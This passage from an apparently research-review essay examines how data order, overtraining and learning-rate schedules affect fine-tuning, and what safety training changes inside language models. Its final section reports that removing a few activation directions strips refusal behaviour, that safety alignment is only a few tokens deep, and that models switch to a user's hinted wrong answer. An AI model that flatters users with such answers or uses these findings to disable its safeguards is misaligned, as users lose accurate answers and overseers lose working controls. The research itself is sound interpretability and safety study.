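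A late stack phase also leaves less language training to build on it, which could explain part of the decline at the intermediate points. But models that began with the stack task were ahead at every checkpoint that Shinnick and colleagues fine-tuned, so the benefit appeared before language pretraining ended. A cleaner test would follow each stack phase with the same amount of ordinary text, as Achille and colleagues always followed the blurred images with 160 epochs of sharp ones.

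The content of the early data matters as well as its timing. When the program removed the oldest symbol instead of the newest, the models did worse than ones with no warm-up. In a synthetic test, shuffling the weights within each part of the network after the stack phase removed most of the warm-up's benefit. The early phase had therefore taught the model something specific, beyond giving its weights a useful scale.

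The effects of early training data can last through a much longer period of later training. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model with 254 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logical derivations and then on about 100 billion tokens of English. It needed 36 billion fewer tokens of English than an ordinary model to reach 80% average accuracy on 17 simple tasks, including word formation and reading comprehension. It finished at 87.4%, while the ordinary model finished at 77.3%. At the end of training, activations in its middle layers were still organised differently from the ordinary model's, and it could match the intact ordinary model with about a third of its own weights removed.

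That gap may be smaller than it looks, partly because it comes from one run per condition. Cheng and colleagues also kept only tasks on which at least one of the models with a formal warm-up had reached 80%, which favours those models over the ordinary one. On a broader test of grammar, all the models levelled off at a similar score. Cheng and colleagues always put the derivations first, so their result shows that the effect lasts, but not that the same data would have failed if it had come later.

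### Two tasks, together or staggered

The order of data can also affect how well later training singles out one behaviour. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, gave a two-layer transformer two conflicting tasks. The model sees four strings, each followed by its first symbol in one task and its last symbol in the other, and has to continue the pattern. If the examples look like "kqzbn: k", the answer to "jaegm:" is "j". If they show the last symbol instead, the answer is "m". Only the examples indicate which task applies.

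In the balanced condition, the two tasks were equally common throughout. In the staggered condition, 90% of the sequences were copy-last at the start, and the share fell gradually to 50%. Bruijns and colleagues counted a model as generalising if it reached 90% accuracy on new sequences for both tasks. They ablated the second layer's attention heads to see which parts of the model each task relied on.

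| | Staggered | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Models that generalised | 100 of 100 | 22 of 100 |
| The same, with new sequences every epoch | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Copy-first accuracy after ablation | 2.1% | 51.9% |
| Copy-last accuracy after ablation | 99.1% | 42.9% |

Most balanced models learned to copy one end of the string but not to tell from the examples which end to copy. They also kept improving on the training sequences, so Bruijns and colleagues describe them as having memorised. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because balanced models also failed when every epoch used new sequences, which left nothing to memorise.

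Among the models that generalised, the balanced ones scored around half on both tasks after ablation, as if they were again choosing an end at random, so both tasks depended on the same attention heads. The staggered ones seem to have copied the last symbol whatever the examples showed. They may have learned copy-last as a default and then added a mechanism for copy-first. However, the two tasks were only partly separated. Bruijns and colleagues also switched the examples to the other task and restored single components from the original run. In staggered models, restoring the input to the second feed-forward block recovered 89% of copy-last performance, but also 55% of copy-first.

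The researchers then fine-tuned the models to refuse one task by answering with a special symbol, while still performing the other, which made up 10% of the fine-tuning data. Balanced models often refused the wrong task early in fine-tuning but later recovered, while staggered models rarely made this mistake. The staggered order therefore mainly avoided a temporary side effect. Patching the fine-tuned models showed that refusal used the same components as the original tasks, which explains why models also refused the other task when the two tasks shared components.

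The copying experiment is weak evidence for a critical period. By my calculation from the schedule, copy-first made up only a third of the staggered training data, compared with half of the balanced data, so the amounts differed as well as the timing. A constant mixture of 15% and 85% also worked in all five models tested, and it too reduced wrong refusals. Models probably learn the more common task first under any uneven mixture. Learning the tasks one after the other seems to be what helps, whether or not the data changes over time.

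A second experiment is much closer to the thought experiment with novels and code. Four-layer models read short profiles of invented people, some of which broke rules such as "anyone named Alice is a builder". During pretraining, the share of rule-breaking profiles either rose from 5% to 80%, fell from 80% to 5%, or stayed at 40%. The total was the same in each case, and every model then had the same fine-tuning on profiles that broke no rules.

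After fine-tuning, all the models wrote rule-abiding profiles when they generated text freely. But when a prompt triggered a particular rule, the models trained on violations late gave less probability to breaking it than the others did. The models trained on violations early did as badly as models whose data had contained 80% violations throughout. The most recent training data doesn't explain this, because before fine-tuning the models trained on violations early had done better than those trained on them late.

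Early settling may partly explain this. The models given violations late relied more on first-layer attention to find the word that triggers a rule, and the first layer's attention weights approached their final values sooner than those of later layers. If the clean early data shaped that layer before it settled, the later violations would have had less effect on it. Bruijns and colleagues suggest this but did not test it, for instance by resetting the first layer before fine-tuning.

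It is uncertain how much of this applies to a real language model. The main profile experiment used 1,200 sentences over 800 epochs, whereas a language model is trained on most of its text only once or a few times. The effect persisted with larger sets of sentences and up to 40 rules, but all the models had the same amount of fine-tuning, and more of it might have removed the difference. In the copying task, models with more specialised components refused the wrong task less often, but the correlation was weaker in four-layer models (−0.21) than in two-layer ones (−0.70). A large model also learns thousands of overlapping tasks from text that isn't sorted by task, so a developer could stagger only a few of them and would have to know in advance which ones later training should keep apart.

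## Whether longer pretraining makes a model harder to change or easier to damage

Some language models become harder to fine-tune the longer their pretraining lasts. This could mean that they become rigid and learn new things slowly, or that they become fragile and lose old abilities as they learn new ones. Rigidity would support premise 3, which holds that later training cannot change a structure that has stopped changing, but fragility counts against it.

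Suppose a developer fine-tunes an early and a late checkpoint of the same model on customer-service conversations. Both reach the same loss on new conversations after 500 steps, but arithmetic accuracy falls from 60% to 55% in the early checkpoint and from 80% to 40% in the late one. The late checkpoint is more fragile because it lost more accuracy. It is no more rigid, because it learned the conversations just as fast and whatever it used for arithmetic clearly did not resist fine-tuning. If it had needed 2,000 steps to reach the same loss, it would have been more rigid as well.

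The two properties can vary independently even in a model with a single weight, w, which pretraining has set to 0:

old loss = ½ × a × w²

new loss = ½ × b × (w − 1)²

The number a is the curvature of the old loss, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the weight w moves away from its best value. Fine-tuning moves w from 0 to 1, which raises the old loss to a/2. Multiplying a by ten makes this damage ten times as large but doesn't change the speed of learning. Dividing b by ten makes learning about ten times slower without changing the final damage.

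### Worse results from more pretraining

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal et al., 2025) fine-tuned six checkpoints of OLMo-1B on conversations with an assistant, using the learning rate that gave each checkpoint its best score on AlpacaEval. In this test, another language model compares the checkpoint's answers with those of a reference model. Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints always performed better. After it, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the one with 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a test of science questions. Its overall performance fell to the level of a checkpoint with 1.5 trillion. The paper calls this effect catastrophic overtraining.

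The lower AlpacaEval score could mean that the later checkpoints were harder to teach to follow instructions, or that fine-tuning damaged abilities from pretraining that good answers also depend on. A second experiment points more clearly to damage. When the researchers trained the same checkpoints to answer questions about images, the later ones learned the new task better but lost more of their performance on several text benchmarks.

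The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This doesn't show that larger models avoid the effect, because 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter, and OLMo-1B began to decline at around 2,500 per parameter. The larger model would have needed more than 17 trillion tokens to reach that ratio.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that in OLMo and MultiBERT, a set of BERT models, longer pretraining could make the result of fine-tuning more sensitive to small perturbations during training. In small vision models, by contrast, longer pretraining had made fine-tuning more stable.

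### Adding noise to the weights

Later public checkpoints have usually been trained on more tokens and have a lower learning rate. To remove the difference in learning rate, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text. Each run had its own cosine schedule that ended at a learning rate of zero.

They first tested fragility without any fine-tuning, by adding random noise to the weights:

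perturbed weight = pretrained weight + γ × s × z

Here γ sets the amount of noise, z is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and s is the standard deviation of the random starting weights in that part of the network. Since s doesn't depend on how long the model trained, every model receives noise of the same absolute size.

The damage, measured as the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss), grew with every increase in pretraining tokens, an effect called progressive sensitivity. As a result, the perturbed model's perplexity follows a U-shaped curve as the pretraining budget increases. At first, extra pretraining improves the base model by more than it adds to the damage. The improvements then shrink while the damage keeps growing, so beyond some budget, more pretraining makes the perturbed model worse. With more noise, this turning point comes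 sooner.

Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. It also moved the weights about equally far regardless of how long pretraining had lasted, so longer pretraining had not made them harder to move.

Developers normally adjust the learning rate to each checkpoint. A smaller rate can compensate for greater sensitivity, though the model may then learn the new task less well. Even with the learning rate that worked best for the new task, the 30-million-parameter model's perplexity on web text eventually worsened with longer pretraining for four of the six tasks shown, including mathematics and code. Its perplexity on the new task worsened for only two. For three tasks, long pretraining made the model more fragile, worsening its perplexity on web text but not on the new task.

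### A model in which every feature adds to the damage

To explain progressive sensitivity, Springer and colleagues analysed a network of two linear layers. Such a network learns the features of its task one at a time, starting with the strongest. (A feature here is one independent component of the mapping from inputs to outputs.) To represent a feature of strength σ, each layer supplies about √σ. The layers multiply, so the weights in one layer amplify any noise in the other. In the ideal case, learning the feature changes the loss after noise by

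2dγ²σ − σ²

where d is the number of inputs. The first term is the extra damage from noise and the second is the benefit of having learned the feature. If d is 100 and γ is 0.05, a feature of strength 2 adds 1 to the damage but takes 4 off the loss. A feature of strength 0.2 adds 0.1 and takes off only 0.04, so the perturbed network would have done better without it. Longer pretraining adds more and more of these weak features.

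The analysis of fine-tuning assumes a second task that uses the same features at different strengths. Without a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, fine-tuning shifts every learned feature to the strength the new task requires, and each shift raises the loss on the original task by the square of its size. A feature that pretraining never learned stays at zero. In this simplified network, then, later training changes only the structure that has already formed, which is nearly the reverse of premise 3.

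A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights reduces the damage but makes the network worse at the new task. Without the penalty, catastrophic overtraining is inevitable in this network if the two tasks differ enough. It seems easier to avoid in real language models, because how they are pretrained affects how fragile they become.

### The role of learning-rate decay

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the problem to learning-rate decay rather than to the number of tokens alone. They argue that decay increases sharpness, another name for the curvature of the loss, and that this makes forgetting worse. For small changes to a well-trained model, the connection between curvature and forgetting is roughly

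rise in old loss ≈ ½ × distance² × curvature in the direction of movement

The learning rate limits curvature because large steps overshoot. In the one-weight example, each training step on the old task multiplies w by 1 − ηa, where η is the learning rate. If ηa is more than 2, every step lands further from the best value than the last, so training cannot settle where the loss curves that sharply. A lower η lets training settle where a is larger. This reasoning applies to plain gradient descent, and nobody has proved that it holds for the optimisers that developers use for language models.

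Rofin and his co-authors estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed, much like the noise test above. They examined SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers held the learning rate constant until a final decay. Sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the decay began. In SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning also rose sharply at that point. The researchers acknowledge that these results are correlational, and developers often change the mix of data at the same stage.

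A more direct test varies the learning rate schedule and keeps the data the same. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each model at its best learning rate. The table compares a constant pretraining rate with the best decaying schedule on each measure.

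| Model | Change in loss before fine-tuning | Change in average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | +0.071 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | +0.127 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, after 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion, after 2 trillion tokens and midtraining | +0.055 | +1.4 |

The constant learning rate gave worse base models but slightly better fine-tuned ones. In the smaller model, decay also led to two to three times as much sharpness. These results support the idea that decay contributes to fragility, but they don't measure forgetting directly, because the scores after fine-tuning combine what a model has learned with what it has kept.

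The final learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because it was zero in all of the controlled runs by Springer and colleagues, and the longer runs still produced more sensitive models. But the longest run also took 32 times as many steps as the shortest at every stage of the decay, including the stages with the lowest rates. The two accounts are therefore compatible if a large amount of training at low learning rates makes a model fragile. Researchers could test this by pretraining models for different lengths of time at a constant rate and then decaying the rate over the same number of steps for all of them.

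### Making pretrained models less fragile

Pretraining can also penalise sharpness explicitly. At each step, sharpness-aware minimisation moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions where the loss stays low nearby, but roughly doubles the compute for each step. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* tested the method on a model with 60 million parameters, pretrained on 192 billion tokens. Fine-tuning on code raised that model's loss on web text by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary model that had learned the code equally well.

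The researchers also compared models at the same pretraining loss. As that loss fell, the ordinary models eventually became more fragile on several datasets, but the sharpness-aware models did not, at least over the range tested. A model can therefore learn more without becoming more fragile, contrary to what the linear network might suggest.

Even a late intervention can reduce forgetting. The same researchers took OLMo-2-1B after 4 trillion tokens and used sharpness-aware minimisation only for a further 50 billion tokens of midtraining, about 1% of the total. Compared with ordinary midtraining, this reduced the loss of benchmark performance by 31% and 22% after fine-tuning on two mathematics datasets and by 35% after fine-tuning on instruction data. It did not help with a music dataset. In smaller models, higher peak learning rates and shorter decays also reduced forgetting, even where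 they made the base model worse. The first few per cent of training therefore do not permanently determine how fragile a model is.

Curvature predicts the damage only approximately. When the weights changed a lot, Springer and colleagues found more damage than curvature predicted, whereas the damage in the sharpness-aware experiments was usually less than predicted. The two studies used different models and fine-tuning data.

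A developer can still limit the damage to a finished model by fine-tuning it with a lower learning rate. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion parameters each at a range of learning rates. Among runs that reached the same training loss, those with lower rates kept more of the model's general abilities. This seems to be because doubling the size of a step doubles the change in the model's activations but less than doubles the improvement in loss. Smaller steps therefore change the activations less for the same improvement. Starting from a later pretraining checkpoint had much the same effect as raising the learning rate.

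Another option is to change the objective gradually. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, begin fine-tuning with

loss = (1 − α) × pretraining loss + α × fine-tuning loss

and raise α steadily from 0 to 1. The early updates then have less reason to overwrite features that both kinds of data need. In OLMo-1B, this reduced the harm from overtraining compared with an abrupt switch, although it requires access to pretraining data. Developers can also prepare for fine-tuning in advance. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a 135-million-parameter model retained post-training better through later fine-tuning if some of the post-training data had been in its pretraining mix.

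The evidence on fragility counts against premise 3. Later training reaches a structure if it changes what the structure does, not just when the model uses it. A higher loss on old text doesn't prove such a change, because the model may have stopped using an ability that is still intact. But Rofin and colleagues also found that fine-tuning rotated the directions in which a model's activations varied, and that in SmolLM3-3B the rotation increased once pretraining entered its decay phase. Fine-tuning therefore changed the model's internal processing, with the largest changes in the checkpoints that had the most pretraining.

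In the customer-service example, the developer damaged arithmetic by accident while trying to teach conversation. It doesn't follow that the same developer could remove one unwanted ability without harming others. If anything, fragility makes that harder, because an update of a given size does more unintended damage.

### Whether long training slows new learning

Researchers disagree about whether overtrained models are too plastic or not plastic enough. Rofin and colleagues describe them as more plastic, meaning that they both learn and forget more readily. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) instead counts catastrophic overtraining as a form of plasticity loss, which it defines as a declining ability to learn from a fixed amount of new training. The paper's experiments measure this decline more directly.

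They trained models with 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting the table of word representations, on eight languages in turn. Each language lasted for 5 billion tokens, and after Russian, the last of the eight, the cycle began again with English. At the end of each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not among the eight languages, and then discarded the copy. They recorded the loss on unseen Vietnamese text every 95 steps and calculated the area under the resulting curve (AUC). A model that improves early has a smaller area than one that reaches the same loss only at the end. Their measure after cycle k is

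change = 100 × (AUCₖ / AUC₁ − 1)

A positive value means the model learned Vietnamese less efficiently than it did after the first cycle. A falling learning rate cannot explain such a decline, because the rate was constant after a short warm-up. Out-of-date optimiser state cannot explain it either, because the optimiser started afresh with each language.

The two smallest models got worse immediately after the first cycle. Larger ones first got better, presumably because knowledge of other languages helped with Vietnamese, and declined later. The 83-million-parameter model began to decline after the seventh cycle. The researchers took the lowest point of each model's curve as the onset of plasticity loss. To locate it more exactly, they added further tests after Chinese and German, which helped with Vietnamese about as much as Russian did. They then fitted a power law:

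onset = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

P is the number of parameters, and the onset is measured in blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling the size of a model multiplies the onset by about 1.8. The formula gives an onset of 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion.

Hernandez-Garcia and his co-authors point out that this is consistent with the results for the OLMo models, where the smaller one declined after about 2.5 trillion tokens and the larger one had not declined by 3 trillion. I would not give this agreement much weight, because one experiment measured how well models performed after fine-tuning and the other measured how efficiently they learned a new language. The fit also uses only eight model sizes, and 7 billion parameters is 22 times the largest of them.

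A model could also be losing plasticity well before the onset, because the curve turns upwards only once that loss outweighs the help from other languages. Larger models reach the onset later, perhaps partly because they benefit more from what they already know.

### Training on an unchanging mix

Cycling abruptly between languages might have caused the decline, and most developers do not train models that way. To test this, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained their 5-, 12- and 27-million-parameter models on a constant mixture of the eight languages. All three eventually became less efficient at learning Vietnamese, so plasticity loss does not require abrupt changes in the data.

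But the decline was slow. The 27-million-parameter model was first tested after 5 billion tokens, and its ability to learn Vietnamese didn't fall below that starting level until it had trained on 475 billion. That is over 17,000 tokens per parameter, about 20 times the ratio for the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. With the repeated cycles, the same model fell below its starting level after 320 billion tokens. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first test in the repeated-cycle experiment came after 40 billion tokens, when the model had had more time to benefit from the other languages.

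These results only weakly support premise 3. Models learned less efficiently after very long training, but premise 3 requires that some structures cannot change at all. Learning Vietnamese is also a different task from altering an existing circuit, and the experiments did not measure whether old structures became harder to modify. The results also don't show that structures formed early are especially hard to change. If a model as a whole learns more slowly, a circuit that formed late in training should be as hard to change as one that formed at the start.

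The formula does not predict that rigidity is already a problem for large models. It predicts that a model with as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V3 would begin to decline at around 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as DeepSeek-V3 had in pretraining. This extrapolates more than a hundredfold in size and to a different architecture, so the estimate is very rough.

### Weight decay and resets

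Nobody has established why language models lose plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tracked several possible signs, including larger weights, inactive neurons, and attention heads that spread their attention almost evenly or concentrated it on very few tokens. In one layer of the 53-million-parameter model, over 95% of the neurons became nearly inactive. But none of these signs matched the loss of plasticity in every model. In the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity, the share of inactive neurons did not increase after the fifth cycle, even though its learning kept getting worse.

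The best-tested remedy is stronger weight decay, meaning a larger λ in

new weight = updated weight − learning rate × λ × old weight

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with different strengths of weight decay (λ, usually 0.1 by default), then fine-tuned the models on 12 tasks. The table gives the best of the λ values they tried. Its last column is based on six reasoning tasks.

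| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

At 20 tokens per parameter, raising λ above the default also improved the base models up to a point, so the improvement after fine-tuning is not surprising. The last row is more informative, because there λ = 0.3 made the base model worse but the fine-tuned model better. However, Han and her co-authors measured how well the models performed after fine-tuning and did not track plasticity during pretraining, so their results don't establish that weight decay prevents the gradual decline seen with Vietnamese. Even 140 tokens per parameter is far less than the roughly 2,500 at which OLMo-1B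 showed catastrophic overtraining.

Other remedies reset parts of the network. Continual Backpropagation periodically gives new random weights to neurons that are rarely active, and Shrink-and-Perturb shrinks the weights and adds noise to them. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest such methods but did not test them on their models. Adding noise after long pretraining is risky because progressive sensitivity means that the same noise then does more damage. A treatment for rigidity could therefore make fragility worse. To find out, researchers would need to measure both how many steps a treated model takes to learn a new task and how much of its old performance remains afterward.

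## What fine-tuning and safety training change inside a model

Suppose a base model contains an attention head that copies whatever answer the user suggests, and safety training makes the finished model ignore such suggestions. Training might have produced this behaviour by changing the head so that it no longer copies. It might instead have left the head unchanged and either altered earlier layers so that the head no longer attends to the suggestion, or strengthened another component that outweighs the head's output.

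One test is to restore the head's pretrained weights in the finished model. If the model starts copying suggestions again, later training had changed the head. If nothing changes, the cause is probably elsewhere. The result applies only to the structure tested, since training that did not change the head may still have changed the earlier layers that control it.

*TuCo* (2025) gives a formula that makes a similar comparison for a whole layer. It takes the layer's input x in the fine-tuned model, passes it through both versions of the layer, and subtracts:

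change = fine-tuned layer(x) − pretrained layer(x)

If the change is zero for every input, the layer still computes the same function, and its output can differ only because its input does. A nonzero change means that training changed what the layer computes, but doesn't show whether it altered an existing circuit or added a new one.

### Why later training might build nothing new

Two weights are enough to show why later training might only reuse what is there. A network multiplies its input by a and then by b, so its one feature has strength ab. A new task requires strength σ:

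loss = ½ × (ab − σ)²

gradient for a = (ab − σ) × b

gradient for b = (ab − σ) × a

If a and b are both zero, both gradients are zero however large the loss is. Changing either weight alone has no effect while the other is zero, so gradient descent never creates the feature. (If only one of them is zero, that weight does have a gradient, and the feature can grow.)

This is why features that pretraining never learned stay at zero in the linear network of Springer and colleagues. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* applies the argument to features that are useful only for the post-training data. If pretraining includes none of that data, post-training can reduce its loss only by changing features that pretraining also uses.

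The obvious objection is that real weights start at random values and are almost never exactly zero. If a and b start out equal and the steps are small, the strength s = ab grows according to

ds/dt = 2s(σ − s)

where t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Starting from a small strength s₀, the feature reaches half of σ after

steps = ln(σ/s₀ − 1) / (2 × learning rate × σ)

With σ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, this takes about 230 steps from s₀ = 0.01 and about 690 from s₀ = 0.000001. Making s₀ 10,000 times smaller only triples the time, whereas making the learning rate ten times lower multiplies it by ten. Whether a feature missing from the base model appears in post-training therefore depends largely on how long developers train and at what learning rate.

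The argument remains weak even though weight decay can shrink unused weights during pretraining. At a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, 100,000 steps reduce a weight that gets no gradient to 5% of its size, and the product of two such weights to about 1/400. In the example above, this shrinkage adds 300 steps. Optimisers that rescale the gradient weaken the argument further, because they can make large updates even when the gradient is tiny.

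Reuse can still be faster. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that once small networks had learned modular addition, they learned variants that need the same hidden features, such as adding 7 to the answer, 2.3 to 6.6 times faster than networks starting from scratch. For a different operation, the speed depended on how the network had implemented addition. Networks with a concentrated circuit took 640 epochs, while those with a distributed one took 1,540, no faster than starting from scratch.

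### Wrappers and the first few tokens

The best-known early evidence that fine-tuning reuses existing capabilities is *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, by Jain and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned small models on artificial tasks and found that this rarely altered the underlying capability. The models typically learned a small transformation on top of it, which the paper calls a wrapper.

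Qi and colleagues (2024) described something similar for refusal in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Safety training had mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. Even a base model is likely to continue with a refusal once a reply begins with "I cannot", so training can achieve a lot just by making that opening more probable. But this finding is about outputs, and either a wrapper or a thorough change in how the model recognises dangerous requests could produce it.

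Other results from 2024 also suggested that later training reuses existing mechanisms. Gupta and Gupta (2026) note in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* that fine-tuning that improved how well a model tracked entities largely preserved the original circuit, and that preference training reduced toxic text by bypassing existing capabilities. The toy models of Bruijns and colleagues also used the same components to refuse a task as to perform it.

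Researchers have since compared activations before and after safety training. However, they often give the safety-trained model a request with chat formatting and the base model the same request as plain text, so the difference includes the effect of the formatting. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, compared three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with their base versions on 200 harmful requests and counted the directions needed to capture 95% of the difference. Using the same formatting for both versions cut the count by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9, leaving 12 to 17 directions out of more than 3,500.

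Some of these directions matter for refusal. Removing the top three lowered the refusal rate from 99% to 0% in Gemma, from 96% to 54% in Qwen and from 97% to 80% in Llama. Removing random directions had almost no effect. But differences between ordinary concepts, such as English and French, also occupy few directions, and a complicated computation can have a simple output. The small number of directions therefore doesn't show how deeply safety training changes a model.

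### Following hints

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B". Models often switched from a correct answer to the hinted one. Gupta et al. searched five models for the attention heads responsible. In three of them, resetting eight heads to their output without the hint reversed 69 to 92% of these switches. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

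Gupta and colleagues then ran a version of the test described above. In the finished model, they replaced the weights that control what these heads attend to and what they write with the base model's weights. The model's tendency to follow hints barely changed, so post-training had not created the behaviour by altering those weights. The test is incomplete because the copied heads still received input from the finished model's other layers, and because the researchers copied only some of the heads' weights in most models.

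Base models often follow hints in plain text. They may seem less prone to do so than finished models because most of them can hardly answer questions in chat format. After training on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, a Llama base model followed hints in chat format as much as a version trained on 939,000 examples. A developer could therefore activate an unwanted circuit without any training data that encourages it.

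Reinforcement learning then strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons with the checkpoint just before it. To find out how, the researchers ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the lowest head that attends to the hinted option. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, this moved the effect of a suggested answer 61 to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. Reinforcement learning had therefore changed what the middle layers attend to, even though the heads that follow hints already existed. The swap doesn't show whether the weights responsible are in those layers or earlier ones.

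All this applies mainly to multiple-choice questions. When models wrote free-form answers, the same heads played only a modest role.

### Trusting the prompt over memory

Gupta and Gupta studied a more useful kind of deference, in which a model follows a passage in the prompt that contradicts what it has memorised. They started mainly from an instruction-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters. Preference training raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 59% to 96% on questions like those used in that training.

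Of the eight heads that mattered most for this behaviour before training, seven were still among the top eight afterwards. None of the eight was among the top eight for recalling facts, so the overlap doesn't just reflect heads that matter for everything. Before training, the researchers had also computed a direction by subtracting the model's average activations when it followed its memory from those when it followed the passage. They tested this direction in two ways:

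- Subtracting it from the trained model reduced the share of answers that followed the passage to 43% on a second dataset, compared with 70% when they subtracted a random direction. The model also gave neither answer more often.
- Adding it to the untrained model reproduced 35% of the gain from preference training, at a strength that caused no serious side effects.

Gupta and Gupta conclude that training largely strengthened existing machinery. This conclusion fits the first result well, but adding the direction left 65% of the gain unexplained. Their starting model had already been post-trained, so this machinery may not date from pretraining.

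### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the zero-gradient problem, because it can reward only answers that the model produces. Developers often also penalise the model for moving away from the probabilities it started with, which *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes as redistributing probability within the pretrained distribution. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal result is

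new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. But if an answer has a probability of one in a million and it alone earns a reward of 1, its probability rises to about 2% when β is 0.1, and to over 99% when β is 0.05. Staying within the pretrained distribution therefore rules out very little in principle. In practice, such an answer is hard to find, because the model has only a 0.1% chance of producing it even once in 1,000 attempts.

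In many cases the correct answer is much less rare than that. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 29 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, when always choosing the most probable token, solved only after reinforcement learning. With random sampling, the original model solved all of them within 64 attempts.

They also tracked features through the training of a similar model. Their method resembles a crosscoder, but each feature keeps the same direction at every checkpoint. The largest change in a feature was almost five times as big in a late layer as in an early one. The features that grew mostly responded to arithmetic symbols, line breaks and answer formatting. Correct answers in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5% of the total, but correct answers in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Adding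 the directions of the amplified features to the original model gave much the same result without any training.

Longer training improved the model's answers as well as their formatting. After 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy reached 40.8% when answers in any format were counted. Du and colleagues found a group of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic, but activating them in the original model recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 percentage points that reinforcement learning had added. At least some of what the model learned was therefore more than a stronger version of a fixed direction.

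Supervised fine-tuning seems to change features more. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained the same base models on the same data with each method, then used crosscoders to compute for each feature

ratio = length in tuned model / (length in base model + length in tuned model)

A ratio near 1 means that only the tuned model has the feature, and a ratio near 0.5 means that both models have it. Most features had a ratio near 0.5, but supervised fine-tuning quickly added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes that continued throughout training. In a 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning on this data lowered accuracy on a test of common sense from 78% to 30%, whereas accuracy after reinforcement learning was 76%.

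The ratio compares only lengths. A feature with a ratio of 0.5 could point in different directions in the two models and affect later layers differently, so the many shared features do not show that fine-tuning left them unchanged.

### Circuits that move during fine-tuning

Other studies found that fine-tuning changes circuits substantially. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned all the weights of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on one task at a time while also training them to preserve a general ability. They estimated how much each connection between components affected the output, and added up the changes:

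circuit distance = sum of |effect after training − effect before training|

The circuits changed a lot, even for a task on which the model already had more than 85% accuracy. Connections in the attention layers changed much more than those in the MLPs. Chen and colleagues conclude that developers who locate a circuit and then train only its components are relying on information that goes out of date as the circuit changes during training.

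Part of this movement may be noise. Circuits extracted from different samples of the same data agreed less well for attention than for MLPs. The researchers interpret low agreement as knowledge that the model has not yet consolidated. But it also means that the estimates for attention are less reliable, which would increase the measured distance even if nothing had moved.

The results do not contradict those of Gupta and Gupta, who followed only the top eight heads. Those heads could stay in place while hundreds of weaker connections change.

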